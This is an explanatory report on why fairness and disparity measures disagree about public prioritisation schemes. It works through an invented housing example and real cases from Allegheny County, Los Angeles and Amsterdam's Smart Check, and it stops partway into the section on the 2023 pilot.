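# Why fairness measures disagree about the same prioritisation scheme

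## How a prioritisation scheme works and what a disparity measure asks of it

Public bodies often have to choose among people because they cannot reach everyone. For example, a city may have fewer supportive flats than homeless applicants, and a benefits office may have fewer investigators than claims. A prioritisation scheme is the full process by which such a body scores people, ranks them and decides whom to select. The scores may come from a questionnaire or from a statistical model that uses administrative records.

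A disparity measure is a number that compares how a scheme treats two groups, such as men and women, as either a difference or a ratio. If a scheme selects 20% of one group and 10% of another, the difference is ten percentage points and the ratio is one half. At 2% and 1%, the ratio is still one half, but the difference is only one percentage point. Researchers have proposed many disparity measures, and Wilms and Heitz (2026) point out in *Fairness vs Performance* that most of them cannot show equality at the same time. A public body checking whether its scheme treats two groups equally therefore has to know what each measure counts.

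### From assessment to outcome

Housing for homeless people is a clear example of a prioritisation scheme. Support services in the United States and Canada often used to work first come, first served, with providers competing for limited funding and rooms, according to *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024). Both countries then required local services to coordinate to improve transparency and efficiency, as *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) explains. Under the new rules, staff measure each applicant's need with a standard tool and rank applicants by need instead of arrival time.

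*Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes four stages in the system Los Angeles then used to allocate housing to homeless people. First, a person answered a survey called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) and received a score from 0 to 17, with higher scores indicating greater vulnerability. Second, a case manager used the score to recommend the person for permanent supportive housing, intended for severe need, or rapid re-housing, intended for moderate need. Allocation was a separate third stage, which required a free unit and a landlord's agreement. Caseworkers reported that many Black clients were recommended for housing but received none because no landlord would accept them. The fourth stage was the outcome, such as whether the person became homeless again within 24 months.

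In a disparity figure, "selected" may mean that a case manager recommended a person for housing or that the person was allocated it. A scheme can treat groups evenly at one of these stages and unevenly at the other, so the figure can depend on which stage it measures.

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that Los Angeles has since stopped using the score to set the order of the queue and now uses it to help decide who is eligible. The change followed evidence that white clients tended to score higher than others and that the survey measured vulnerability poorly. In July 2024, the regional homelessness authority also took over matching people to supportive housing from staff in eight separate areas.

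Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, still ranks applicants by score. In 2020 it replaced the survey with a statistical model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment. The model uses county records, such as those of shelter stays, court cases and health care, to give each applicant a score from 1 to 10. A vacancy goes to the individual or family with the highest score on the waiting list, though a staff member remains responsible for each referral, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

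Applicants with high scores must still go through several steps before they are housed. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps under the first version of the model, which the county updated in 2025. Staff check which programmes an applicant qualifies for and add the applicant to the matching waiting lists. They remove anyone they cannot reach every 45 days, unless the person is in a shelter or an outreach programme. A housing provider with a free slot asks for a referral and enrols the client. Even enrolment "does not guarantee housing", because the client may turn the offer down or be in hospital or in jail.

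### Scores, places and the thing the scheme looks for

Each person has a score, and the ranking orders everyone by score. The number of places determines the cut-off, the score a person needs to be selected. In *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing such schemes, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) sort everyone by score and take the top *k*, where *k* is the number of places, so the cut-off is the score of the *k*th person. In Allegheny County in 2019, about 800 units came free, while more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed. The county fills family units and single units from separate queues, so the cut-offs differ. Families with a score of seven or more are among the most likely to get housing, whereas a single person needs a ten.

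The scheme is meant to find need, which here means serious harm within a year if no help comes. No one can see that at an interview, so the people who build a score use a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for need. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, lists four, each within twelve months of the assessment: an inpatient mental health stay, which followed 12% of assessments in the data behind the model; a jail booking (16%); four or more emergency-room visits (24%); and a shelter stay or contact with street outreach workers (32%). Each percentage is a base rate, the share of a group that has the condition the scheme looks for. Base rates can differ between groups.

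There is reasonable evidence that the four events the model uses to stand in for harm track something serious. The county compared the model's predictions with deaths, which the model does not predict, and found that people in the top tenth of predicted risk were about twice as likely as the rest to die within a year. But the events also reflect contact with institutions. The county can observe the two health events only for people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so it could use only 13,673 of its 18,008 past assessments to model them. Cheng and colleagues also relay a concern from earlier research that proxy outcomes may miss how homeless people themselves experience their situation.

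The choice of proxy changes people's positions on the list. The 2025 update added future homelessness to the model, and it now makes up half the score. In the county's data, 38% of men and 26% of women were homeless again within a year. Although nobody's circumstances had changed, the share of women among single applicants scoring ten fell from 30% to 23% with the new component. Among families scoring seven or more, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%.

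The words "if no help comes" raise a second difficulty. If a woman stays out of hospital because she got a flat, her record shows no harm, and she looks like someone who never needed the flat. The county dealt with this by training the updated model only on people who had not received housing, and by giving extra weight to those who most resembled the people who had. An auditor who checks a live scheme against later records faces the same problem, which gets worse the more effective the help is.

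So far selection has meant something good, but it can also mean a fraud check or a housing inspection that ends in a fine. Saleiro and colleagues separate assistive interventions from punitive ones, and the wider term burdensome selection covers any selection that leaves a person worse off, including an investigation that clears them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a high selection rate means that a group is well served if the scheme offers housing and heavily investigated if it looks for fraud. In a housing scheme the worse mistake is usually to miss someone in need, while in a fraud scheme it is to investigate someone who did nothing wrong.

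### The two-by-two table

Each person a scheme assesses either has the condition or does not, and the scheme either selects them or does not, which gives four combinations. These are the four for housing, with their usual statistical names in brackets.

| | In need | Not in need |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Gets a place and needs it (true positive) | Gets a place without being in need (false positive) |
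| Not selected | Needs a place and misses out (false negative) | Misses out, but is not in need (true negative) |

An auditor fills in one such table for each group. For most of the common measures, the auditor divides the number in one box by the total for a row, a column or the whole table, and the choice of total determines which people are counted. The auditor then compares the results across groups.

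| People counted | What the measure counts among them | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | Share selected | Allocation rate |
| People in need | Share selected | Recall (the remainder is the false negative rate) |
| People not in need | Share selected | False positive rate |
| People selected | Share in need | Precision |
| People with the same score | Share in need | Calibration, if the share is the same in every group |

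Calibration needs the scores themselves as well as the four boxes, since it looks at people score by score.

Each line describes the scheme from a different position. An applicant who knows only that she has applied can look at the allocation rate to see how people from her group fare. For someone who will come to serious harm without a flat, the figure that matters is recall, the chance that the scheme reaches a person like him. Precision is of little use to either of them, but it matters to the official who has to justify the places already given out, and perhaps to a taxpayer. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) makes roughly this distinction, in which measures that group people by their actual condition fit the standpoint of the people being evaluated, and measures that group them by the decision fit that of the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*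 (2022) makes the same point about hiring, where workers care about measures that start from their own traits and employers care about measures that start from their own decisions.

In practice, organisations do seem to choose measures according to their role. Allegheny County, which has housing places to allocate, calls precision the best measure of its model's performance because it shows how many of the households at the top of the list would come to harm without housing. This is a judgement about performance rather than fairness. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), which is about a different scarce service, recommends comparing recall between groups, because a difference in recall means that people in need do not have an equal chance of getting help.

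In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of which people to count over as a moral one. In their account, counting over a set of people assumes that everyone in it has an equal claim to whatever the scheme distributes. Requiring equal allocation rates makes sense if all applicants have the same claim to a flat. Requiring equal recall makes sense if need creates the claim, and it ignores how people not in need are treated. Conditioning on the score treats people with the same score as having equal claims, so the case for it depends on how good the score is.

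The account fits some lines of the table better than others. Allocation rate, recall and the false positive rate all measure how often people are selected, and selection is something that happens to a person. Precision measures how many of the people selected are in need. Those people already have their places, so it is hard to see what they would be claiming from one another. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* reports an argument in favour of precision, which is that nobody knows on the day of the decision who will come to harm, so it is fairer to judge the decision-maker on groupings that were visible at the time. The people the table counts as "in need" can be identified only by later events or a careful estimate.

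### Two groups and 400 places

This report uses an invented example to apply all the measures to the same people. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants for supportive housing, and the public body has 400 places. A score sorts the applicants into three bands. In both groups, 80% of people in the high band are in need, compared with 50% in the middle band and 20% in the low band. The groups differ only in how many members fall into each band.

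| Score band | Share in need | Group A: applicants (of whom in need) | Group B: applicants (of whom in need) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 300 (240) | 100 (80) |
| Middle | 50% | 300 (150) | 300 (150) |
| Low | 20% | 400 (80) | 600 (120) |
| Total | | 1,000 (470) | 1,000 (350) |

The base rate is 47% in A and 35% in B. In total, 820 people are in need, so even a perfect score would leave 420 of them without a place. The example simplifies real allocation in two ways. Need is known directly rather than inferred from a proxy outcome, and everyone the body selects accepts the place and moves in, so recommendation and allocation coincide. If a band has more people than there are places left, the body draws lots, and the people drawn are in need at the same rate as their band as a whole.

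The body could hand out its 400 places in many ways, and three are enough to set the measures against each other.

| | A, high band | A, middle band | B, high band | B, middle band | Places for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 and 100 |
| Scheme 2 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 and 200 |
| Scheme 3 | 210 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 210 and 190 |

Scheme 1 gives places to the people with the highest scores, regardless of group. The high band contains exactly 400 people, so they fill all the places. Scheme 2 gives each group 200 places and fills them with the group's highest scorers. Scheme 3 does the same but gives A 210 places and B 190, so that a person in need has the same chance of getting a place in either group, apart from rounding.

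Schemes 2 and 3 apply a different cut-off to each group. Wilms and Heitz prove that, for a broad family of fairness measures, the rules that sacrifice least of the decision-maker's own goal have this form, although for some measures the rule favours people below a cut-off over people above it. Both schemes still sacrifice some of that goal. In the table, Scheme 2 moves 100 places from people in A's high band to people in B's middle band, compared with Scheme 1, and Scheme 3 moves 90.

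## Allocation rates: who receives the service

A group's allocation rate is the share of its members that a scheme selects. A scheme satisfies statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, when this rate is the same for every group. Johnston and colleagues call this allocation parity. Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020) call it independence in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, their pre-launch audit of Allegheny County's model. Their version requires that an equal share of each group receive unfavourable outcomes.

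A group's allocation rate is the number of its members who receive housing divided by the number of members the auditor counts, so it depends on who is counted. According to Los Angeles County (2025), Black people make up 9% of the county's residents and 31% of its homeless people. If they received 31% of the housing places, their rate per homeless person would match everyone else's, but their rate per resident would be more than four times as high. An auditor who counts only the people whom staff have assessed leaves out anyone who never reached an assessment.

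### Equal rates overall and equal rates at the same score

The overall allocation rate is a suitable measure for an applicant who does not yet have a score. Once staff have assessed her, it is more relevant to compare her chance of receiving the service with that of people from another group whom staff judged equally needy. Conditional parity requires equal allocation rates across groups among people who are alike on some accepted ground, which is usually the score but can also be veteran status or time spent homeless, for example.

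The three schemes in the invented example give these rates for groups A and B.

| | Scheme 1: A and B | Scheme 2: A and B | Scheme 3: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30% and 10% | 20% and 20% | 21% and 19% |
| High band | 100% and 100% | 67% and 100% | 70% and 100% |
| Middle band | 0% and 0% | 0% and 33% | 0% and 30% |
| Low band | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

Scheme 1 satisfies conditional parity in every band, yet an applicant from A is three times as likely to get a place as an applicant from B. Scheme 2 removes that gap by treating applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. In the high band, two thirds of A's applicants and all of B's get a place. In the middle band, none of A's applicants and a third of B's get one.

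A group's overall rate is the average of its rates in each band, weighted by the share of its members in that band. Under Scheme 1 this gives 0.3 × 100% = 30% for A and 0.1 × 100% = 10% for B, so the whole gap comes from the different shares of each group in the high band. Under Scheme 2 it gives 0.3 × 67% = 20% for A, and 0.1 × 100% + 0.3 × 33% = 20% for B. The body has offset the difference in scores by treating people in the same band differently, in B's favour.

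The two kinds of parity conflict here because the body uses the score to decide who gets a place. A lottery among all 2,000 applicants would satisfy both, since everyone in every band would have a 20% chance, but it would reach only about 164 of the people in need, whereas Scheme 1 reaches 320.

### Allegheny County's change of score

Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT survey with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) in August 2020, partly because research suggested that the survey was racially biased. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the new score narrowed the gap between Black and white clients. They used 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two thirds of them from before the change. They counted an assessment as served if a housing provider then enrolled the client, which does not always lead to a home. Because they counted assessments rather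 than people, a client with three assessments appears three times.

| Share of assessments served | Black clients | White clients | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 points | 0.82 |
| After the change | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 points | 0.84 |

Providers enrolled a larger share of each group after the change, but a gap remained. The difference between the two enrolment rates grew slightly, while their ratio moved slightly closer to one. Both shifts are too small to show that the new score made the allocation more equal or less equal.

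The gap before the change had the same structure as Scheme 1. White clients averaged 8.4 out of 16 on the survey and Black clients 7.5. Black and white clients with the same survey score were equally likely to be enrolled. Anyone who accepted the survey as a measure of need could therefore have said that the county treated equally needy people equally, and that the overall gap reflected only differences in need.

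Cheng and colleagues then used the new model to score the old cases. The average scores were almost equal, at 6.5 for Black clients and 6.3 for white clients on a scale of 1 to 10. But among clients who would have scored nine or ten, providers had enrolled white clients at a higher rate. The clients and decisions were the same as before, and only the score used for the comparison had changed. The two scores correlate weakly (about 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so an auditor comparing people with the same score will compare quite different groups depending on which score they use.

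After the change, enrolment followed the new score much more closely, and people with high scores were more likely to get a service. Black and white clients whom the county ranked by their AHA scores had similar enrolment rates. Among the highest scorers, the earlier racial gap seemed to have closed, but the estimate was too uncertain for a statistical test to confirm this.

### The fallback survey and the eligibility rules

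Most of the remaining gap appeared among clients who had taken a second assessment, a short survey called Alt-AHA built from the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted harm. The AHA model needs county records, and some applicants have few. Staff must therefore give the survey to people whose county record is less than 90 days old, people who have recently arrived or do not live in the county consistently, and people fleeing domestic violence. The county ranks each of these clients by the higher of the two scores, so the survey can raise a person's position on the list but not lower it.

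White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to take the Alt-AHA survey (24.5% against 11.8%), largely because the county had thinner records on white clients. Among those who took it, providers enrolled 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients. A rule intended to protect people with missing records therefore gave white clients a second chance at a high score more often. This could plausibly explain how a fairly even score led to an uneven allocation, but the study covers only 399 Alt-AHA assessments.

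The eligibility rules may also contribute to the racial gap. Federal and local policy gives priority to some groups, including veterans and people who are chronically homeless (broadly, those with a disability and a long history of homelessness). After the change, 38.6% of white clients and 35.4% of Black clients were chronically homeless. White clients were also more likely to report a disability, while Black clients were more likely to be veterans. When Cheng and colleagues allowed for these factors, the racial gap among Alt-AHA clients was no longer statistically significant. However, the estimated gap hardly shrank, and significance was lost mainly because the estimate became less certain. There were too few cases to tell whether the eligibility rules explain the gap.

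The pandemic makes the before-and-after comparison even harder. Pennsylvania issued a stay-at-home order in March 2020, five months before the new score launched, and the county changed its programmes to get more people indoors. Enrolment rose for both groups. The racial gap narrowed briefly after the launch and widened again about a year after the order, but neither change was statistically significant. One of the researchers had also led the tool's development, which would be more of a worry if the study had found that the tool closed the gap.

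### What the county has done since

The county still uses both the model and the fallback survey. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates that it lacks enough data to score about 5% of cases. In the study, staff used the survey in 18% of single-adult assessments after the change, partly because they can also use it for reasons other than missing data.

The 2025 update may have made the fallback survey matter more, because future homelessness is now half of the main score and the fallback survey barely predicts it. The usual test of such a prediction is how often a tool scores a person who later has the outcome above one who does not. Random scores would do this 50% of the time. For future homelessness, the main model does it 68% of the time and the fallback survey 55%. Applicants with thin records therefore compete for the same places on a score that carries little information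 about half of what the main score measures. No one has shown whether this widens or narrows the racial gap.

When the Allegheny County Department of Human Services tested the updated model, it compared the racial make-up of the top scorers under the old and new versions. Among single applicants with a score of ten, the Black share rose from 52% to 53%, which is close to the 53% of past assessments, across all household types, that involved Black clients. This comparison is useful evidence about the scores, but it does not measure allocation rates because it does not cover enrolment, where Cheng and colleagues found a gap.

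The county's own account is more favourable. *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023), a page the county has since updated, describes the model as "shown to improve equity in the allocation of housing resources". It cites the audit by Castillo and colleagues, which raised few concerns about fairness. That audit used historical data and preceded the launch, so it could not examine how staff would use the fallback survey. The enrolment figures support the narrower claim that the new score is more even between Black and white clients than the old one.

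### Los Angeles: uneven scores and even placements

In Los Angeles, scores differed by race, but placements apparently did not. *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System*, by the news organisation The Markup, analysed almost 140,000 VI-SPDAT assessments from 2016 to 2022. Among adults, 32% of white people received a high score (12 or more out of 17), compared with 28% of Latino people and 26% of Black people. The gaps persisted after the reporters allowed for age, sex, veteran status, year and part of the county. On every component of the survey, Black adults were less likely than white adults to gain a point, so no single question was responsible. The widest difference was on substance use, where 35% of white adults and 24% of Black adults scored a point.

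The scores mattered for housing. Fewer than 9% of adults with a score of 11 were waiting to move into a home that staff had matched them to, compared with more than 33% of those with a score of 17. Even so, the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) told the reporters that the racial differences in scores had not carried over into placements. The Markup could not check this claim because its data held only each person's latest status. But the claim fits an earlier finding by a LAHSA committee, reported by Johnston and colleagues, that Black clients received permanent supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other groups, although they returned to homelessness much more often.

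An audit of scores alone would therefore have criticised Los Angeles and passed Allegheny County's new model, while an audit of allocation rates would have done the reverse.

Equal placement rates would still be unfair to Black clients if a larger share of them were in serious need, and some evidence suggests that the survey understated their need. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) reports on a three-year project to revise the Los Angeles survey. The researchers linked 71,747 assessments to two years of later county records and looked for signs of harm, such as emergency hospital visits, jail bookings and deaths. The survey predicted these events little better than chance. Among people who later experienced one, the survey's implied risk averaged 5.9 percentage points lower for Black clients and 3.2 points lower for Latino clients than for white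 clients.

Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate?*, found a similar pattern in 57,767 records from Utah covering the VI-SPDAT and three related tools. People of colour received lower scores than white people, yet they had among the highest rates of return to shelters when they did not get housing. Men, older people and veterans also scored lower than their counterparts, despite often facing higher risks.

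### What replaced the survey in Los Angeles

The CESTTRR researchers cut the survey from 35 questions to 19 and changed the points for each answer. In their tests, the difference in implied risk fell to 0.7 points for Black clients and 0.2 for Latino clients, and the predictions improved modestly. The new version is called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. LAHSA planned to train staff during 2025, and each provider was to switch to the new tool after its training. Training sessions were still running in April 2026, according to *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026).

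The authority had already reduced the role of the score. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) requires an adult to have a score of at least eight, or a recommendation from a meeting of caseworkers, to be considered for supportive housing. Staff then rank most candidates by how long they have been homeless or enrolled in a programme. Candidates must also have identification and proof of their social security number on file, unless the home does not require these documents or no candidate who has them is available.

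This threshold is hard to reconcile with the advice from CESTTRR, which recommended giving priority to people with higher scores but did not want a minimum score for eligibility. The reason is that, as in Scheme 1, groups can have different average scores even on an unbiased tool, so a single cut-off can still produce unequal allocation rates. In the researchers' words, "Fair prioritization is not the same as fair allocation of resources."

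Los Angeles County says an evaluation of the new tool will examine whether it scores people of colour more equitably. Comparing placements as well would show whether more even scores lead to more even access. The future of the wider system is uncertain. LAHSA reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development announced that it was immediately suspending all its funding to the authority and the local homelessness system.

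### Unequal need and biased measures of need

The main objection to statistical parity is that it ignores differences in need. In the invented example, a larger share of A's applicants are in need. Scheme 2 equalises the rates by moving 100 places from a band where 80% of applicants are in need to one where 50% are, so about 30 fewer places go to people in need.

Equal rates also do not show whom the body selects within each group. Suppose it gave A's 200 places to A's highest scorers but filled B's 200 places by lottery. Both rates would still be 20%, but only about 70 of the people selected from B would be in need, compared with 130 if the body had used the scores. A careless or hostile official could therefore meet the target and still serve one group badly.

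Conditional parity avoids the first problem by comparing people with similar needs, but it relies on a measure of need that may be biased. Suppose a faulty survey had placed 100 of B's neediest applicants in the middle band. Scheme 1 would turn all 100 away, yet the rates within each band would still be equal for both groups. Only the overall rates of 30% and 10% would suggest that something might be wrong.

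Allegheny County before 2020 looks like a real example of this. The gap vanished among people with the same survey score but reappeared when researchers used a score that predicted harm better. That score's proxy outcomes can also misstate need, though in different ways.

This reply gives a public body good reason to investigate a gap in allocation rates, but it does not make equal rates the right target. Forcing the rates to match will leave some needier people without help if need differs between groups, and so will accepting the gap if the measure of need is biased. A public body can't tell from the allocation rates which of these is happening, so someone has to test the score against outside evidence, as the researchers in Allegheny County and Los Angeles did.

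Every other ground for comparison needs the same care. If members of one group are less likely to have complete identity documents, a comparison limited to people who have them could show equal rates while the group as a whole received less housing. An auditor can start from the overall rates and add the grounds one at a time, noting where the gap closes. The body then has to defend its use of that ground. In Allegheny County before the change, the gap closed when the comparison accounted for the survey score, and the county had already concluded in 2018 that the survey was poor at identifying the people at greatest risk.

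## Error rates: who is missed and who is wrongly selected

Error rates take into account whether people have the condition a scheme looks for, whereas allocation rates count everyone the scheme selects. An auditor who knows which applicants were in need, or which benefit claims contained a mistake, can count the people with the condition whom the scheme missed and the people without it whom it selected.

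### Six measures from four boxes

The measures all come from the two-by-two table of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Calculation | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | The chance that the scheme selects a person who has the condition |
| False negative rate | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | The chance that it misses a person who has the condition |
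| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | The chance that it selects a person who does not have the condition |
| False positive share | FP ÷ everyone in the group | The chance that a member of the group, about whom nothing else is known, is a wrong selection |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | The chance that a selected person has the condition |
| False discovery rate | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | The chance that a selected person does not have the condition |

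Precision and the false discovery rate add up to 100%, so a ten-point gap between two groups in one is also a ten-point gap in the other. The ratios between groups can still differ widely. If precision is 98% for one group and 96% for another, the ratio of the two is close to one, but the second group's false discovery rate is 4%, twice the first group's 2%.

People often describe the false positive rate, the false positive share and the false discovery rate all as "the share wrongly flagged", but each is a share of a different group. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that are flagged, so it matters most to a woman who knows she filled in her benefit claim correctly. An association that wants to know how much needless trouble a fraud check brings to its community as a whole would look at the false positive share, which is the share of all the community's claims that are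 wrongly flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of the files on an investigator's desk that were wrongly flagged.

The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that does not have the condition. Two groups can therefore have the same false positive rate but different false positive shares if their base rates differ.

### Which mistake does more harm

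In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) focus on false negatives because a missed case in health care can threaten someone's life. They note that in criminal justice the priority may be false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend.

Supportive housing is closer to health care. An applicant in need who gets no flat may be in hospital or in jail within the year. An applicant who is not in need loses nothing by getting a flat, but somebody else then misses out on the place. Under Scheme 1 in the invented example, 80 places go to people who are not in need, while 500 people in need go without.

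A fraud check directly harms the people it wrongly selects. Amsterdam's welfare investigators can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by the investigative news organisation Lighthouse Reports. An investigation can also delay payments that the applicant needs.

An applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed usually gains at public expense, but the mistake can also hurt them later. Amsterdam can reclaim money that it should not have paid, which pushes some people into debt. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected better checks on new applications to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

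### Error rates under the three schemes

These are the error rates for groups A and B in the invented example.

| | Scheme 1: A and B | Scheme 2: A and B | Scheme 3: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 51% and 23% | 34% and 37% | 36% and 36% |
| False positive rate | 11% and 3% | 7.5% and 10.8% | 7.9% and 10% |
| False positive share | 6% and 2% | 4% and 7% | 4.2% and 6.5% |
| False discovery rate | 20% and 20% | 20% and 35% | 20% and 34% |

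Scheme 1 fills every place from the high band, where 80% of people in both groups are in need. Its false discovery rate is therefore 20% for both A and B, and an official who reported only that figure would find no disparity. But in group A, a person in need has a 51% chance of a place, compared with 23% in group B, because the high band contains 240 of the 470 people in need in A and 80 of the 350 in B.

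Scheme 2 equalises the allocation rates, which gives B slightly higher recall because B has fewer people in need to share its 200 places. Scheme 3 equalises recall, but it reaches 293 people in need instead of the 320 under Scheme 1, and about a third of the places it gives to B go to people who are not in need.

Now suppose the 2,000 people are benefit claimants, the condition is a mistake in the claim, and selection means an investigation. The numbers stay the same, but A now has the grievance under Scheme 1. A claimant from A who made no mistake has an 11% chance of being investigated, against 3% for one from B. A's high recall, which was an advantage when the body was giving out flats, now means investigators find a larger share of A's mistakes than of B's.

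### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud check that would spread its mistakes evenly. A caseworker there reads each welfare application and can send it to the investigations department. A city official told reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, which puts the false discovery rate of the ordinary process above 50%. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to do the first reading instead. It was meant to flag fewer applications and to be right about a larger share of them.

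Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It looked for "investigation-worthy" applications, meaning those that deserved a closer look, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and sent the city tests to run on records that the city could not share under privacy law. These results come from the first version of the model.

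| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, so a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

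Counting people shows how both can be true. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, of whom 137 were not investigation-worthy. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, of whom 177 were not investigation-worthy. Wrong flags were therefore a smaller share of all flags in the non-Dutch group (33%, compared with 40% in the Dutch group). But the rates imply that the non-Dutch group also had fewer applicants who were not investigation-worthy, about 403 compared with about 530. Among these applicants, the risk of being flagged was about 44% for non-Dutch applicants (177 in 403) and 26% for Dutch applicants (137 in 530).

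The same arithmetic gives a recall of about 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for non-Dutch applicants, so Dutch applicants whose files deserved a closer look were more likely to be missed than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports had results for three sets of records, but does not say which set these figures describe: the data used to train and test the model, a trial without consequences known as the pre-pilot, or the live pilot. The base rates they imply, 47% and 60%, suggest the training and test data, where more than half the records were labelled "investigation-worthy". But the non-Dutch false positive share is 1.29 times the Dutch one, which also fits the 30% difference reported for the pre-pilot. In everyday work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The comparison between measures holds for either dataset, but the 44% false positive rate should not be taken as the rate that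 the city's ordinary applicants faced or would face.

### The city's choice of measure

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly across groups. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups.

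The false positive share fits a concern for groups better than a concern for the individual applicant who has done nothing wrong. Suppose the city had brought the non-Dutch share in the table down to the Dutch level of 13.7%, with the same base rates. Of the 403 non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their files, 137 would have been wrongly flagged, or 34%, against 26% of their Dutch counterparts. The city would have met its target, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about a third more likely to face an investigation than a blameless Dutch one. This gap is even harder to defend if the base rates reflect biased labels.

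### Reweighting the training data

In the pre-pilot, the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they erred in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

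To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training records. Ionescu and colleagues describe the standard technique, which weights each record by how common its combination of group and condition would be if the two were unrelated, relative to how common it actually is. In the invented example, 820 of 2,000 people are in need, so each group would have 410 if need were equally common in both. A has 470, so each counts as 0.87 of a person, and B has 350, so each counts as 1.17. People not in need are weighted up in A and down in B, so the two groups have the same base rate in the weighted data.

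Amsterdam gave investigation-worthy applications less weight if they came from people with non-Western nationalities and more if they came from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other applications. On the old data, this made the two groups' false positive shares almost equal, and the city's internal tests showed a 20% improvement on the caseworkers' accuracy.

Other gaps widened, including the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not checked the results for parents at all. When base rates differ between groups, some conflict between these measures is mathematically unavoidable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results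 for migrant women.

Reweighting can also narrow the gap between groups by missing more people in one of them. Ionescu and colleagues tested it on simulated data, including a case where a minority made up a fifth of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. The gap in false negative rates narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more people in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

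In a housing scheme, those 82 people would be applicants in need who lost their chance of a flat. In a fraud check, they are people whose mistakes go unexamined, which makes reweighting easier to defend in Amsterdam than it would be in Allegheny County. The case for reweighting also depends on the labels, which were correct by assumption in the simulations. Amsterdam's labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation. Reweighting corrected some of the error if caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, but if the labels were right, it trained the model to miss real problems in one group.

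### The 2023 pilot

Smart Check went live in a 2023 pilot that covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July.

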